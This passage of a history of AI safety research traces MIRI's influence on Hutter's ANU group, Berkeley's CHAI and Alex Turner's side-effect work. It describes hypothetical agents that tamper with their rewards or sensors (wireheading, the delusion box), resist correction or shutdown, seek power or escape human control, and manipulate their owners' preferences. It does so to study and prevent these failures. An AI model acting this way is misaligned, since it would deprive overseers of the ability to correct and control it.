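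Filan also asked why economists had shown so little interest, given that programs already trade shares and bid for advertising. Oesterheld answered that traders have good reason to hide their code, and that in an auction usually only the seller reveals an algorithm. Mutual transparency would matter more if, for example, charities tried to win one another's cooperation by publishing the code of the AI systems that manage their donations. Critch defended the simple models by pointing out that Thomas Schelling began a study of nuclear deterrence with small examples of games. Researchers still use the FairBot construction. For example, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives its equilibrium from Löb's theorem in an appendix.

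## Reward tampering and self-modification: the group at the Australian National University

Marcus Hutter's group at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra worked with AIXI, his mathematical model of an ideal agent. Hutter published a book on AIXI in 2005, years before his students held workshops with MIRI's support. People at MIRI and on its forums feared that an AI might rewrite its own goals or seize control of its reward signal. Hutter's students could ask whether AIXI, or a variant of it, would do either, and could sometimes prove the answer.

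### AIXI and the delusion box

At each step, AIXI takes an action $a$ and receives a percept $e$, which consists of an observation and a reward. It does not know its environment, so it considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. If the shortest program for an environment $\nu$ is $K(\nu)$ bits long, that environment starts with weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, so a 10-bit program has about a thousand times the weight of a 20-bit one. AIXI predicts its percepts with the weighted average

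$$\xi(e_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(e_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t}).$$

As percepts arrive, AIXI gives more weight to the programs that predict them well, and it always picks the action with the highest expected total reward. The next percept may depend on the whole history, unlike in a Markov decision process. No computer can run AIXI, but Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, reported that an approximation had learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a simple form of poker without being given the rules. He also considered how AIXI might behave in human society, and called the subject "essentially unexplored terrain".

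Researchers in Hutter's field had already begun to worry about reward signals. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) cites Hutter's 2005 book for an early discussion of "reward hacking". In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own observations. As Bill Hibbard summarized their argument in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), an agent that uses the box can give itself a reward of 1 at every step, while one that leaves it alone averages less than 1, so an agent that maximizes reward will use the box. Hibbard noted that their arguments looked formal but were not complete proofs.

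### Workshops in Canberra

MIRI reached ANU's students through MIRIx, a program that reimbursed people for running their own workshops. MIRI hoped to introduce more people to AI safety problems and to find researchers to invite to its main workshops or hire. It listed Tom Everitt, one of Hutter's doctoral students, as the contact for Canberra. MIRI ended the program in 2024.

Jan Leike, another of Hutter's students, had attended a MIRI workshop before coming to Canberra. In the acknowledgements of the ANU dissertation *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) thanked MIRI for making it possible to run MIRIx workshops. Leike also thanked four fellow students, among them Daniel Filan and Mayank Daswani, for encouragement to read more of LessWrong and Slate Star Codex, a blog with many of the same readers. Forum ideas could therefore reach the group both through MIRI's workshops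 and through students who already read the forum.

### Three ways to value the future

One of these workshops led to *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016), which models agents that can change themselves. At every step, the agent chooses both an action in the world and either the policy or the utility function that its next version will have. A utility function scores histories of actions and percepts. An ordinary reward-maximizing agent is the special case in which the score is the latest reward.

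Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The agent discovers that, because of a bug, typing a certain command will make its utility function return 1 whatever happens. Whether it types the command depends on how it values the future, and Everitt and colleagues distinguished three possibilities.

| Agent | Utility function it applies to the future | Policy it expects to follow | View of self-modification | Main risk |
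|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Either present or future | Seeks it | Cares only about surviving |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | Indifferent | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present one | The one it will have by then | Avoids harmful changes | Resists correction |

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and good chess earns 0.6 per step, for a total value of $0.6/(1-0.9) = 6$. The hedonistic agent expects its new utility function to score every step at 1, so it values typing the command at 10 and types it. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing well whatever it types, so it values both choices at 6 and may type the command by chance. The realistic agent foresees that typing the command would make it content with any result, so it would play carelessly. If careless play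 earns 0.1 per step, typing the command has a value of $0.6 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.5$ by its current utility function, so it keeps that function.

To avoid harmful changes, an agent therefore has to judge the future by its present goals and predict how a modified version of itself would behave. The ignorant agent judges by its present goals but does not make that prediction.

Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will always act optimally by its original utility function. Because the agent gives every percept a positive probability, a successor that would act badly after some percept has a strictly lower expected value than one that keeps the original policy. An optimal agent would therefore not choose it, and the same reasoning applies to each successor in turn. They admitted that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological",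 because these agents are defined as measuring value by their original utility function. Hibbard had proved in 2012 that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. The new theorem covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties, so it rules out accidents that Hibbard's result allowed.

The theorem does not rule out that the realistic agent will tamper with the chess program so that it reports false victories, because this changes the agent's percepts, not its utility function. The model also assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do. And if the designers got the original utility function wrong, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to fix it, for the same reason that it refuses to type the command. MIRI's researchers had named this problem corrigibility, and Everitt and colleagues cite them for it.

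According to its acknowledgements, the paper "grew out of a MIRIx workshop", so MIRI helped to bring it about. But all four authors were at ANU, and much of the material was older. Orseau and Ring, and separately Hibbard, had already discussed value functions equivalent to the realistic one. The informal claim that agents will protect their goals came from Omohundro's 2008 essay, which appeared in the proceedings of an artificial general intelligence conference series where Hutter's students also published. The four would probably have reached a similar theorem without MIRI, though perhaps later. Hibbard can't be placed clearly inside or outside MIRI, since the title page of his *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) lists both the University of Wisconsin and MIRI. Filan went on to a doctorate at Berkeley.

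Some of the programs AIXI considers stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpreted the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. This probability adds nothing to expected reward, so death counts as a reward of 0. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent has no reason to prefer death. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, life is never better than death and the agent may seek to die. In a model without death, the same subtraction would not change the agent's behaviour. MIRI's writers had long discussed self-preservation, but this result depends on a feature peculiar to AIXI.

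### Rewards that cannot be trusted

In a companion paper, *Avoiding wireheading with value reinforcement learning*, Everitt and Hutter dealt with tampering from outside the agent. They used "wireheading" to mean an agent taking over its reward sensor, and suggested that an agent should treat reward as evidence about what its designers want rather than as the thing to maximize.

A year later, Everitt, Hutter and three researchers at DeepMind wrote a less hopeful analysis. They extended the Markov decision process to give each state a true reward and an observed reward that may be corrupt. For example, a house robot may find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum observed reward. They proved that if corruption can take any form, every policy has a worst-case loss at least half that of the worst policy.

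The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. In the first world, baking cakes is truly worth 1 and standing in the shower is worth 0, but the robot observes a reward of 1 for both. In the mirror image, every true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$, and the corruption changes so that the robot observes the same rewards as before. The robot therefore behaves identically in both worlds, and its total true rewards in the two worlds over $t$ steps add up to $t$, so it can do well in one only by doing badly in the other. Even with strong limits on corruption, an agent that treats reward as evidence can do almost as badly as possible, so the earlier suggestion was not enough by itself.

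Everitt and colleagues found two partial remedies. One is to let the agent learn about a state from elsewhere, for instance by asking a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is good. The other came from MIRI, where Jessica Taylor had proposed "quantilizers", which choose at random from among the good options instead of taking the one that looks best. Suppose that at most $q$ of $|S|$ states are corrupt, and that at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the states offer a reward of $\delta$ or more. An agent that picks at random among the states with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, and stays there, can expect a true reward per step of at least

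$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{q}{(1-\delta)|S|}\right).$$

If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the best choice of $\delta$ is about 0.97, which guarantees about 0.94.

They tested this in a small gridworld where one tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. With four other tiles that correctly showed a reward of 0.9, a standard learning algorithm observed an average reward of 0.92, but its true average was 0.009. The best quantilizer's true average was 0.77. With only one 0.9 tile, this fell to 0.38, and results varied widely between runs. The method needs good states to outnumber corrupt ones, and a general version would require far too much data and computation.

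Everitt and colleagues thanked Taylor for comments on quantilization and cited Taylor's paper as its source. Their formal treatment of reward corruption extended a standard model, and they acknowledged an Australian Research Council grant. Without MIRI, the group would probably still have proved the impossibility theorem, but perhaps would not have had quantilization as a remedy.

Everitt came to Canberra already interested in Hutter's theory. Stockholm University's *He became an AI researcher* describes studies in mathematics, philosophy and AI, and Lifeboat Foundation's *Tom Everitt, MSc* records a master's thesis on universal induction, the method of prediction that AIXI uses. Everitt's ANU dissertation on safe artificial general intelligence combined the work on self-modification and corrupt rewards. The group's *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) surveyed the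 wider field. Everitt then joined DeepMind, where the subject became part of a broader study of causal incentives. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguished tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs, and described design principles that together remove the incentive for both.

### Agents that must predict one another

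Leike's best-known collaboration with MIRI began with a problem in game theory. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in a repeated game will come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone, if each gives some probability to the strategy that the others actually follow. Beliefs that meet this condition contain a "grain of truth". It is hard to find a large set of strategies that also includes the best responses of players whose beliefs cover that set.

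Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give an example from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some fixed step, or until the first defection, and then always defect. The best response is a strategy of the same kind, so this set of strategies has the grain of truth property. If the players also consider tit for tat possible, the best response may fall outside the set. In general, a player who predicts by Bayes' rule needs more computing power than the player it predicts, and two players can't each have more than the other.

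Hutter had listed this as an open problem in 2009. The solution used reflective oracles, idealized prediction devices that Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano had developed at MIRI and presented in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). Taylor also used them for cooperation. A program can ask such an oracle whether some program $T$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is above $p$ and "no" if it is below. If it is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

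This freedom to answer at random matters when a program is written to contradict the oracle. Suppose $T$ queries the oracle about whether $T$ will output 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if the answer is "no".

- If the oracle always says "yes", $T$ never outputs 1, so the correct answer is "no".
- If the oracle always says "no", $T$ always outputs 1, so the correct answer is "yes".
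- If the oracle says "yes" with probability $r$, $T$ outputs 1 with probability $1-r$. Unless this equals ½, the oracle has to give one definite answer, which leads back to a contradiction.

The only solution is $r = ½$. $T$ then outputs 1 with probability ½, the case in which the oracle may answer at random. The oracle can still give useful information about $T$, since it must say "yes" when asked whether $T$ outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.4.

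Leike and colleagues considered all environments that a program with access to such an oracle can simulate. Such a program can also compute a player's weighted average over these environments. It can compute a best response too, since the player can ask the oracle which action is worth more and accept a random answer when two are equally good. The set therefore contains players who reason about the whole set, and their beliefs contain a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues also proved that one reflective oracle is "limit computable", meaning that an ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the oracle's answers, although nobody can tell when it has settled.

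A grain of truth does not ensure good play if the players must also learn the rules of the game. A player may start out so sure that unfamiliar actions lead to disaster that it never tries any. Leike and colleagues avoided this with Thompson sampling, in which a player repeatedly draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. Such players explore enough to approach a Nash equilibrium in any unknown computable game.

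Each side supplied an essential part of this result. The problem came from game theory and was already on Hutter's list. Leike had worked on Thompson sampling with Hutter and others, and the oracle came from MIRI. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor had stated without proof in 2015 that an agent with such an oracle could compute an optimal policy, and the joint paper proved it. By the time MIRI announced the result in *New paper* (2016), Leike had become a research fellow at FHI.

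The collaboration later resumed with *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), whose authors include Hutter, Leike and Taylor. The paper adds an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future policy. Another author introduced it in the LessWrong post *new paper on reflective oracles and grain of truth problem*.

### Leike's dissertation and Cohen's unambitious agent

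The grain of truth result is in the last main chapter of Leike's dissertation, most of which concerns AIXI itself. Hutter had described AIXI as the most intelligent agent by a formal measure. Leike proved that this measure depends so heavily on the starting weights that it is "entirely subjective". With badly chosen weights, AIXI can believe that it will lose all future reward if it departs from some arbitrary policy, and it will follow that policy as long as doing so yields even a little reward. Thompson sampling does better, since its value approaches the best possible in every environment of the class. Leike credits Hutter with the theory behind the thesis and with insisting on complete rigour in its proofs. The chapters on AIXI answer questions from Hutter's research program, and MIRI's influence on them is hard to detect.

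Michael Cohen worked with Hutter at ANU before starting a doctorate at Oxford. One of their first joint papers, written with Elliot Catt, was on an agent that learns to act optimally in general environments, according to ML Anthology's *Hutter, Marcus*. The paper continued Leike's line of research. Cohen's best-known result from this period is in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020), which describes an agent that works with a human operator in a sealed room. The agent maximizes only the reward in the current episode, which ends if the operator opens the door. Power over the outside world therefore brings it no reward, and instrumental convergence does not apply.

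The agent might still come to believe, wrongly, that its reward depends on events outside the room. Cohen and colleagues dealt with this by giving less weight to models that need more memory, and by assuming that every model with this mistake needs more memory than the correct one. They proved that the agent eventually has no incentive to seek outside power and earns at least as much reward as a human would in its place. The guarantee fails if the assumption about memory is false, and it holds only in the long run, so the agent could be dangerous early on.

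The 2019 version, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, acknowledges the same Australian Research Council grant as the paper on corrupt rewards, along with a scholarship from Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research. It also thanks Everitt, Wei Dai and Paul Christiano for "very valuable feedback". Dai and Christiano were prominent on the forums, but Cohen did not record what changed in response to either one's comments.

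## Uncertainty about human goals: the people at Berkeley's CHAI

AIXI also interested Nick Hay, a computer science student in New Zealand who later took a doctorate at Berkeley. *Optimal agents* (Hay, 2005) described artificial intelligence as the study of agents that achieve what people want, and suggested ways to extend Hutter's theory. Hay's short story about what can go wrong with such an agent appears in Lifeboat Foundation's *Nick J. Hay, M.S*. A stamp collector connects a device to the internet for a year. The device predicts how many stamps would result from every series of messages it could send, then sends the series that yields the most. The world ends up "filled with stamps". Hay explained that the device would not realize its owner wanted something more modest, because its complete design contains no step at which it would consider the question.

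Hay's doctoral research under Stuart Russell was on a different subject, how a program should choose its computations. Suppose a program can take action A, worth 0.5, or action B, which is worth 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. Without more information it should take A, because B's expected value is only 0.4. If a simulation would reveal what B is worth, the program could take B when B is good and A when it is not, for an expected value of $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.7$. The simulation is worth running if doing so reduces the program's payoff by less than the 0.2 it adds. When many simulations are possible, the choice becomes a Markov decision process in which the states are the program's beliefs and the actions are to simulate again or to stop and act. Hay proved bounds on how many computations an optimal policy performs. He also trained a program to choose its own simulations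 in the board game Hex, and it outperformed a standard method when only a few simulations were allowed.

Russell had worked on this question since around 1990, so the dissertation continued the supervisor's research more than MIRI's. Hay may have brought a concern about safety to Berkeley, and his biography on The Org mentions an interest in developing AI safely for humanity's benefit. But it is unconfirmed whether he held a post at SIAI, as MIRI was then called. Neither that biography nor the Lifeboat Foundation's lists one, and neither credits him with influencing Russell. MIRI lists Hay at a workshop in June 2015, but by then Russell had been discussing the dangers of AI for some time.

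### Russell before CHAI

In the late 1990s Russell ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" and came away thinking that most AI researchers had little interest in the long-term impact of their field. He recalled this in an interview with the charity evaluator GiveWell, recorded in its notes, *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014). By then he thought the main obstacle to research on AI risk was the lack of a technical framework. He suggested that about a dozen researchers spend a week or two developing one together, and expected that publishing it and getting useful results would take a few more years.

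Russell also said that nobody knew how to write a utility function that rules out unacceptable decisions, a problem that such a framework would have to address. Training a machine with rewards does not avoid the problem, because somebody must still define when the machine receives a reward. He thought Bostrom's "paperclip argument", about a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, applied to both methods.

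Russell knew of MIRI's work, although GiveWell's notes do not mention MIRI and none of the four people he recommended for further interviews worked there. According to Timelines, the 2009 edition of his textbook with Peter Norvig was the first to mention Friendly AI and cite Yudkowsky. Other MIRI ideas may have reached him through Bostrom, who co-edited a 2008 book with chapters by Yudkowsky.

The mathematics came from Russell's own research. Reinforcement learning is a way of finding the best behaviour for a given reward function. In 1998, two years before MIRI existed, Russell proposed studying the reverse problem, inverse reinforcement learning, which is to find the reward function that explains observed behaviour. A commuter who takes a slow coastal road every morning, for example, probably values the view or dislikes traffic. But behaviour never fully determines the reward function.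 The commuter's choice is even consistent with caring about nothing, since every route would then be equally good.

### The assistance game

Russell founded CHAI in 2016, with headquarters at Berkeley and branches at Michigan and Cornell. In 2020 it had nine faculty investigators and about 25 doctoral students, and was funded mainly by donations. Russell (2020), in *CHAI 2020 Progress Report*, summarized its approach in three principles. A machine's objective should be to help people realize the future they prefer, it should be explicitly uncertain about what that future is, and it should treat human behaviour as evidence of what people prefer.

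The assistance game turns these principles into mathematics. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan introduced it in 2016 under the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". It changes the Markov decision process in four ways:

- a human and a robot both act at each step, and the next state depends on both actions;
- the reward function has an extra parameter $\theta$, which stands for what the human wants;
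- the human knows $\theta$, while the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values;
- both players receive the same reward.

If $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the two players' actions at step $t$, both try to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right].$$

Suppose a robot is about to bring someone a drink. The right drink gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0, and the robot thinks the person wants tea with probability 0.6 and coffee with probability 0.4. If it acts at once, it should bring tea, for an expected reward of 0.6. If it waits for the person to point at a cup, the delay reduces the reward by 0.1, but the robot can then bring the right drink for a reward of 0.9, so it waits. The person shares the reward and so has a reason to point. In the original form of inverse reinforcement learning, the person acts as if alone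 and would gain nothing by pointing.

The robot behaves differently if it begins 95% sure that the person wants tea. Acting at once is then worth 0.95 and waiting for a signal only 0.9, so it brings tea immediately. If the person wanted coffee, they had no chance to correct the robot first. "The Off-Switch Game" (2017) applies the same reasoning to shutdown. Russell conceded that a robot can still resist being switched off if it wrongly thinks it knows human preferences perfectly. Ryan Carey's critique of assistance games also discusses this weakness.

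CHAI's researchers later relaxed parts of the model. In inverse reward design, the robot treats the reward function its designers wrote as evidence of what they wanted. That evidence is reliable mainly in situations like those the robot trained on, so the robot becomes cautious in new ones. Another paper, "The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit", covers people who are still learning what they like. Its first author was Lawrence Chan, who had been an intern at CHAI.

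### How much of the value learning problem it covers

At MIRI, Soares and Fallenstein counted choosing beneficial goals among their main challenges, and MIRI used the term "value learning" for the idea that a machine should learn these goals because nobody can write them all down. The assistance game makes this idea precise for a machine that knows which goals are possible and how people's actions depend on their goals. MIRI's researchers also asked where that knowledge would come from.

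One gap is that the robot can't learn a preference its starting beliefs rule out. If it considers only tea and coffee, no amount of pointing will teach it that the person wants water. Russell called it an open question whether some universal distribution over preferences could prevent such mistakes, and whether a machine could compute with it. The robot also needs a correct model of how people choose. A common model assumes that people pick better options more often but sometimes make mistakes. Russell objected that this model ignores how much more accurate people are when a decision is easy.

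The basic game also assumes that $\theta$ never changes. Real preferences do change, and Russell warned that a machine built on this assumption might freely modify them. For example, it could make its owner fond of whatever drink is easiest to bring. MIRI's researchers had also asked how a machine should keep a goal when its understanding of the world changes. The assistance game avoids that question by fixing the set of states in advance.

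The assistance game formalizes part of the value learning problem, but there is little evidence that MIRI supplied the idea. Russell had described the problem in 2014 and had been working on the method since 1998. Hadfield-Menell attended a MIRI workshop in August 2016, but the paper had been public since June. MIRI's influence on CHAI is clearer in the research on shutdown, where Russell credited Soares and colleagues with the earlier definition of incorrigibility.

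The two organizations also wanted different readers. CHAI sent most of its papers to the most selective conferences on machine learning, AI and robotics, because Russell wanted its approach to become normal there rather than stay within a "relatively small and cloistered AI safety community". Its researchers therefore had a strong reason to build on models that reviewers already knew.

### Critch and the machine with two masters

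Andrew Critch brought work from MIRI to CHAI more directly than anyone else. He left MIRI in 2017 and worked full-time at CHAI until 2021. The work he brought included his bounded version of Löb's theorem. Russell wrote that MIRI had conjectured the result but found it hard to formalize rigorously enough for peer review, and that Critch developed the proof at MIRI and took it through review at CHAI.

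Critch's best-known theorem from this period concerns a machine that serves two people, companies or countries. John Harsanyi had shown that if these "principals" hold the same beliefs, the machine should maximize a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) proved that when the principals' beliefs differ, each principal's weight should instead rise or fall according to how well that principal predicted what the machine observes.

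They looked for policies that are "Pareto-optimal", which means that no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for the other. Let $V^j(\pi)$ be the utility that principal $j$ expects from a policy $\pi$, judged by that principal's own goals and probabilities. The proof begins with a geometrical fact. A machine can choose between two policies at random, so the pairs of expected utilities that it can offer form a convex shape. Every point on the best edge of this shape maximizes some weighted sum. A Pareto-optimal policy $\pi$ therefore maximizes

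$$w^1 V^1(\pi) + w^2 V^2(\pi)$$

for some starting weights $w^1$ and $w^2$ that add up to 1. (If one weight is 0, the machine must also break ties in that principal's favour.)

The next step is to break each expectation down by what the machine might observe. Let $L^j(h)$ be the probability that principal $j$ gave in advance to the observations in a history $h$, taking the machine's own actions as given. A principal's expected utility is a sum over histories, and each history counts in proportion to $L^j(h)$. How likely the machine was to take those actions does not affect the comparison, because both principals know its policy. So after history $h$ the machine should choose the action $a$ that maximizes

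$$w^1 L^1(h)\,V^1(h, a) + w^2 L^2(h)\,V^2(h, a),$$

where $V^j(h, a)$ is the utility that principal $j$ expects if the machine takes action $a$ after history $h$.

Suppose the two principals start with equal weights, and the first gives an event a probability of 0.8 while the second gives it 0.2. If the event happens, the weights become proportional to $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ and $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$, or 0.8 and 0.2 after rescaling. If it does not happen, they become 0.2 and 0.8. The table adds a second event, which both principals regard as independent of the first event. Each principal gives it the same probability as before.

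| What the machine has observed | First principal's weight | Second principal's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The event happened | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| The event did not happen | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Both events happened | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| One happened and the other did not | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule, but each weight measures a principal's influence over the machine, not the probability that the principal is right. If the principals hold the same beliefs, $L^1$ and $L^2$ are always equal, so the weights stay fixed and Harsanyi's theorem follows.

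Critch and Russell illustrated the result with a cake. Alice is 90% sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. A robot that always cuts the cake in half gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$. Both therefore prefer this policy, which is in effect a bet on the colour, to sharing the cake.

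No robot with fixed weights can follow that policy. Once the robot sees the cake, Alice and Bob agree about what each division would give them. If Alice's weight is $r$ and Bob's is $1-r$, then whatever the colour, giving Alice everything scores $30r$, an equal split scores 20 and giving Bob everything scores $30(1-r)$. The robot would give Alice everything only if $r$ were at least ⅔, and Bob everything only if $r$ were at most ⅓.

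A principal who keeps predicting badly will lose nearly all influence, although bad forecasts do not make anyone's interests less important. A poor country with few experts could lose its share of a jointly owned machine this way. Critch and Russell would answer that both sides accept the arrangement beforehand because each expects to gain. That defence requires both sides to know each other's beliefs and still disagree, which Critch and Russell call a critical assumption. The losing side may also want to renegotiate after seeing the results. The theorem also doesn't set the starting weights, so the two sides must bargain over them, which may be the hardest part.

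As this work became more formal on its way into an academic department, the mathematics changed little, but much of the original motive moved into the background. Critch gave both MIRI and CHAI as affiliations in an earlier version, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), which opens with the first superhuman AI systems and two nations that might build one together or race to build their own. The paper with Russell keeps the main steps of the proof but opens with AI's growing part in society's decisions, and its abstract lists contracts, treaties, joint ventures and robots as applications. Nishant Desai, Critch and Russell published a further version in 2018 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

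### Students, interns and visitors

CHAI trained newcomers through courses, seminars, internships and an annual workshop. Russell and Dragan taught a Berkeley course on human-compatible AI in spring 2016, and Critch and Russell taught one on the safety of artificial general intelligence in fall 2018. CHAI's doctoral students helped choose and mentor the interns, who included Alex Turner in 2018. The workshop grew from 30 participants in 2017 to 150 in 2020, when it took place online. According to Russell, slightly more than half of the 2020 participants said the workshop had significantly changed their work, though they were reporting to its hosts, which may have biased their answers.

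CHAI also had personal ties to MIRI. Russell served on MIRI's advisory board, and several CHAI students and staff advised people who had attended MIRI's workshops for computer scientists.

Rohin Shah switched from programming languages to AI safety and joined CHAI in fall 2017. One of Shah's papers there, "Preferences implicit in the state of the world", extended the idea behind assistance games. A robot usually learns what people want by watching them, but Shah and colleagues showed that it can also learn from a single look at a place where people have been. If a fragile vase stands unbroken in the middle of a busy room, people have probably taken care to walk around it. The robot can infer that it should avoid the vase too, without a separate rule against side effects.

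Shah also started the *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly collection of summaries and opinions about new research. By September 2020 it had more than 1,700 email subscribers, a Mandarin edition and a team of 12 that had summarized almost 1,500 papers. Each issue also appeared on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where readers could learn about conference papers they might otherwise have missed. Academic subscribers could also learn about forum posts from the newsletter.

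Daniel Filan's doctoral research at Berkeley differed from his earlier work in Hutter's group. With Critch, Russell and others, he studied whether trained neural networks divide into clusters of closely connected neurons, which might make them easier to understand. Russell mentioned in September 2020 that some CHAI students planned a podcast, and Filan launched AXRP that December. His first guests were CHAI colleagues, including Shah and Critch, who discussed the theorem about two principals. Long interviews can cover what papers usually omit, such as how researchers came to an idea and what they doubt about it.

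Not all later visitors came from MIRI or a doctoral program. Nisan Stiennon finished a Stanford doctorate in algebraic topology in 2013, worked on YouTube's recommendations at Google and then joined OpenAI, where he trained language models to summarize articles and books. In 2021 he turned to game theory with support from the Center on Long-Term Risk, Oesterheld's former employer. In 2022 he began a fellowship for research on agent foundations at CHAI, with Critch as his advisor, according to the Future of Life Institute's page *Nisan Stiennon*. MIRI had called its research program agent foundations, and Critch was now supervising that kind of work at a university.

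### Embedded agency

MIRI's vocabulary is most visible in CHAI's plans for "embedded agency", the study of agents that are part of the world they act on. Markov decision processes don't model this relationship. Russell credited Orseau and Ring, who devised the delusion box, and recent work from MIRI with pointing out that outside events can alter a real system's computations. Such systems might interfere with their own sensors, or rewrite themselves to be easier for people to understand and so gain people's trust. He thought any theory with meaningful guarantees of beneficial AI would need a better account of embedded agents, and hoped CHAI would collaborate with MIRI on it.

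The plan had little visible effect on CHAI as an organization. CHAI (2022) published a shorter progress report whose table of contents has no section on future plans, where embedded agency had appeared two years earlier. CHAI's *Progress Report* for the year to April 2023 calls ChatGPT's release a turning point and an opportunity to pay more attention to regulation. CHAI students published 32 papers that year, and four students finished doctorates.

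Individual researchers continued to work on related questions. The 2020 plans included Michael Dennis's work on agents whose beliefs about other agents depend on the policy they themselves choose, and Dennis's 2023 dissertation dealt partly with self-referential claims.

In September 2026, CHAI's staff page still listed Critch as a part-time research scientist with interests in logical uncertainty and open-source game theory, the two subjects he had worked on at MIRI. It also listed Michael Cohen, Hutter's former collaborator, as a research fellow under Russell. Cohen studies the conditions under which an advanced planning agent would escape human control in order to control its own inputs. He has designed agents meant to avoid those conditions, for example by being pessimistic or imitating people. The page is only a rough guide to who was active in 2026, since one professor's entry still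 announces a move to Princeton in July 2018.

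## Side effects and power-seeking: Alex Turner at Oregon State

Alex Turner wrote on LessWrong about his move into alignment research, first as it happened and then looking back four years later. He began a doctorate in computer science at Oregon State University in 2016 and worked at first on computational chemistry. By January 2018 he had finished the Sequences, Yudkowsky's series of essays on rationality, and had seen an advertisement for a summer internship at CHAI that required a strong mathematical background and a research proposal. Turner recalled in *Swimming Upstream* (2018) that he doubted his mathematics and had not yet read any results in AI safety.

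Turner opened "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper whose authors included Paul Christiano, and saw that it was 29 pages long. He picked the problem that interested him most and tried to solve it himself. After about twenty minutes of thought, he came up with "whitelist learning", a method for limiting an agent's side effects, which became his proposal to CHAI. He assumed the idea was either old or flawed, so he spent some time trying to break it and ran experiments on it.

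Soon afterwards he discussed his preparations for safety research with Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality, a training nonprofit with close ties to MIRI. "Why are you working on molecules, then?" she asked. Turner's advisor did not share his view that safety measures for more advanced agents were important. Changing subject meant leaving a paid research position with no promise of money after the summer, and he thought he might have to end his studies or take on serious debt. He asked for advice on a mailing list for the Center's alumni, and safety researchers at universities and at organizations including MIRI replied. CHAI accepted him, and he spent the summer of 2018 working under Dylan Hadfield-Menell and a new advisor at Oregon State, Prasad Tadepalli.

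In the acknowledgements of his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) thanked Tadepalli for letting him follow his own research directions "even before their sense was apparent". His funding came largely from outside the university, and he thanked the Long-Term Future Fund, the Center for Effective Altruism and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative as well as Oregon State. His co-authors included Hadfield-Menell, Rohin Shah and Andrew Critch, all from CHAI.

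### Penalizing changes in ability

A side effect is a change that an agent makes although its task does not require it. For example, a robot told to cross a room may break a vase on the way because its instructions did not mention the vase. Earlier methods measured how much the agent had changed the state of the world, while Turner proposed measuring how much it had changed what it is able to achieve. The two measures can differ, since a bomb in an empty desert moves a lot of sand but affects almost nobody's plans.

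Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, turned this idea into a penalty. The designer supplies a task reward $R$ and some auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$, which can be random. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the total discounted reward that the agent could earn under $R_i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued $R_i$ as well as possible. Let $\varnothing$ be the action of doing nothing. The agent maximizes

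$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)},$$

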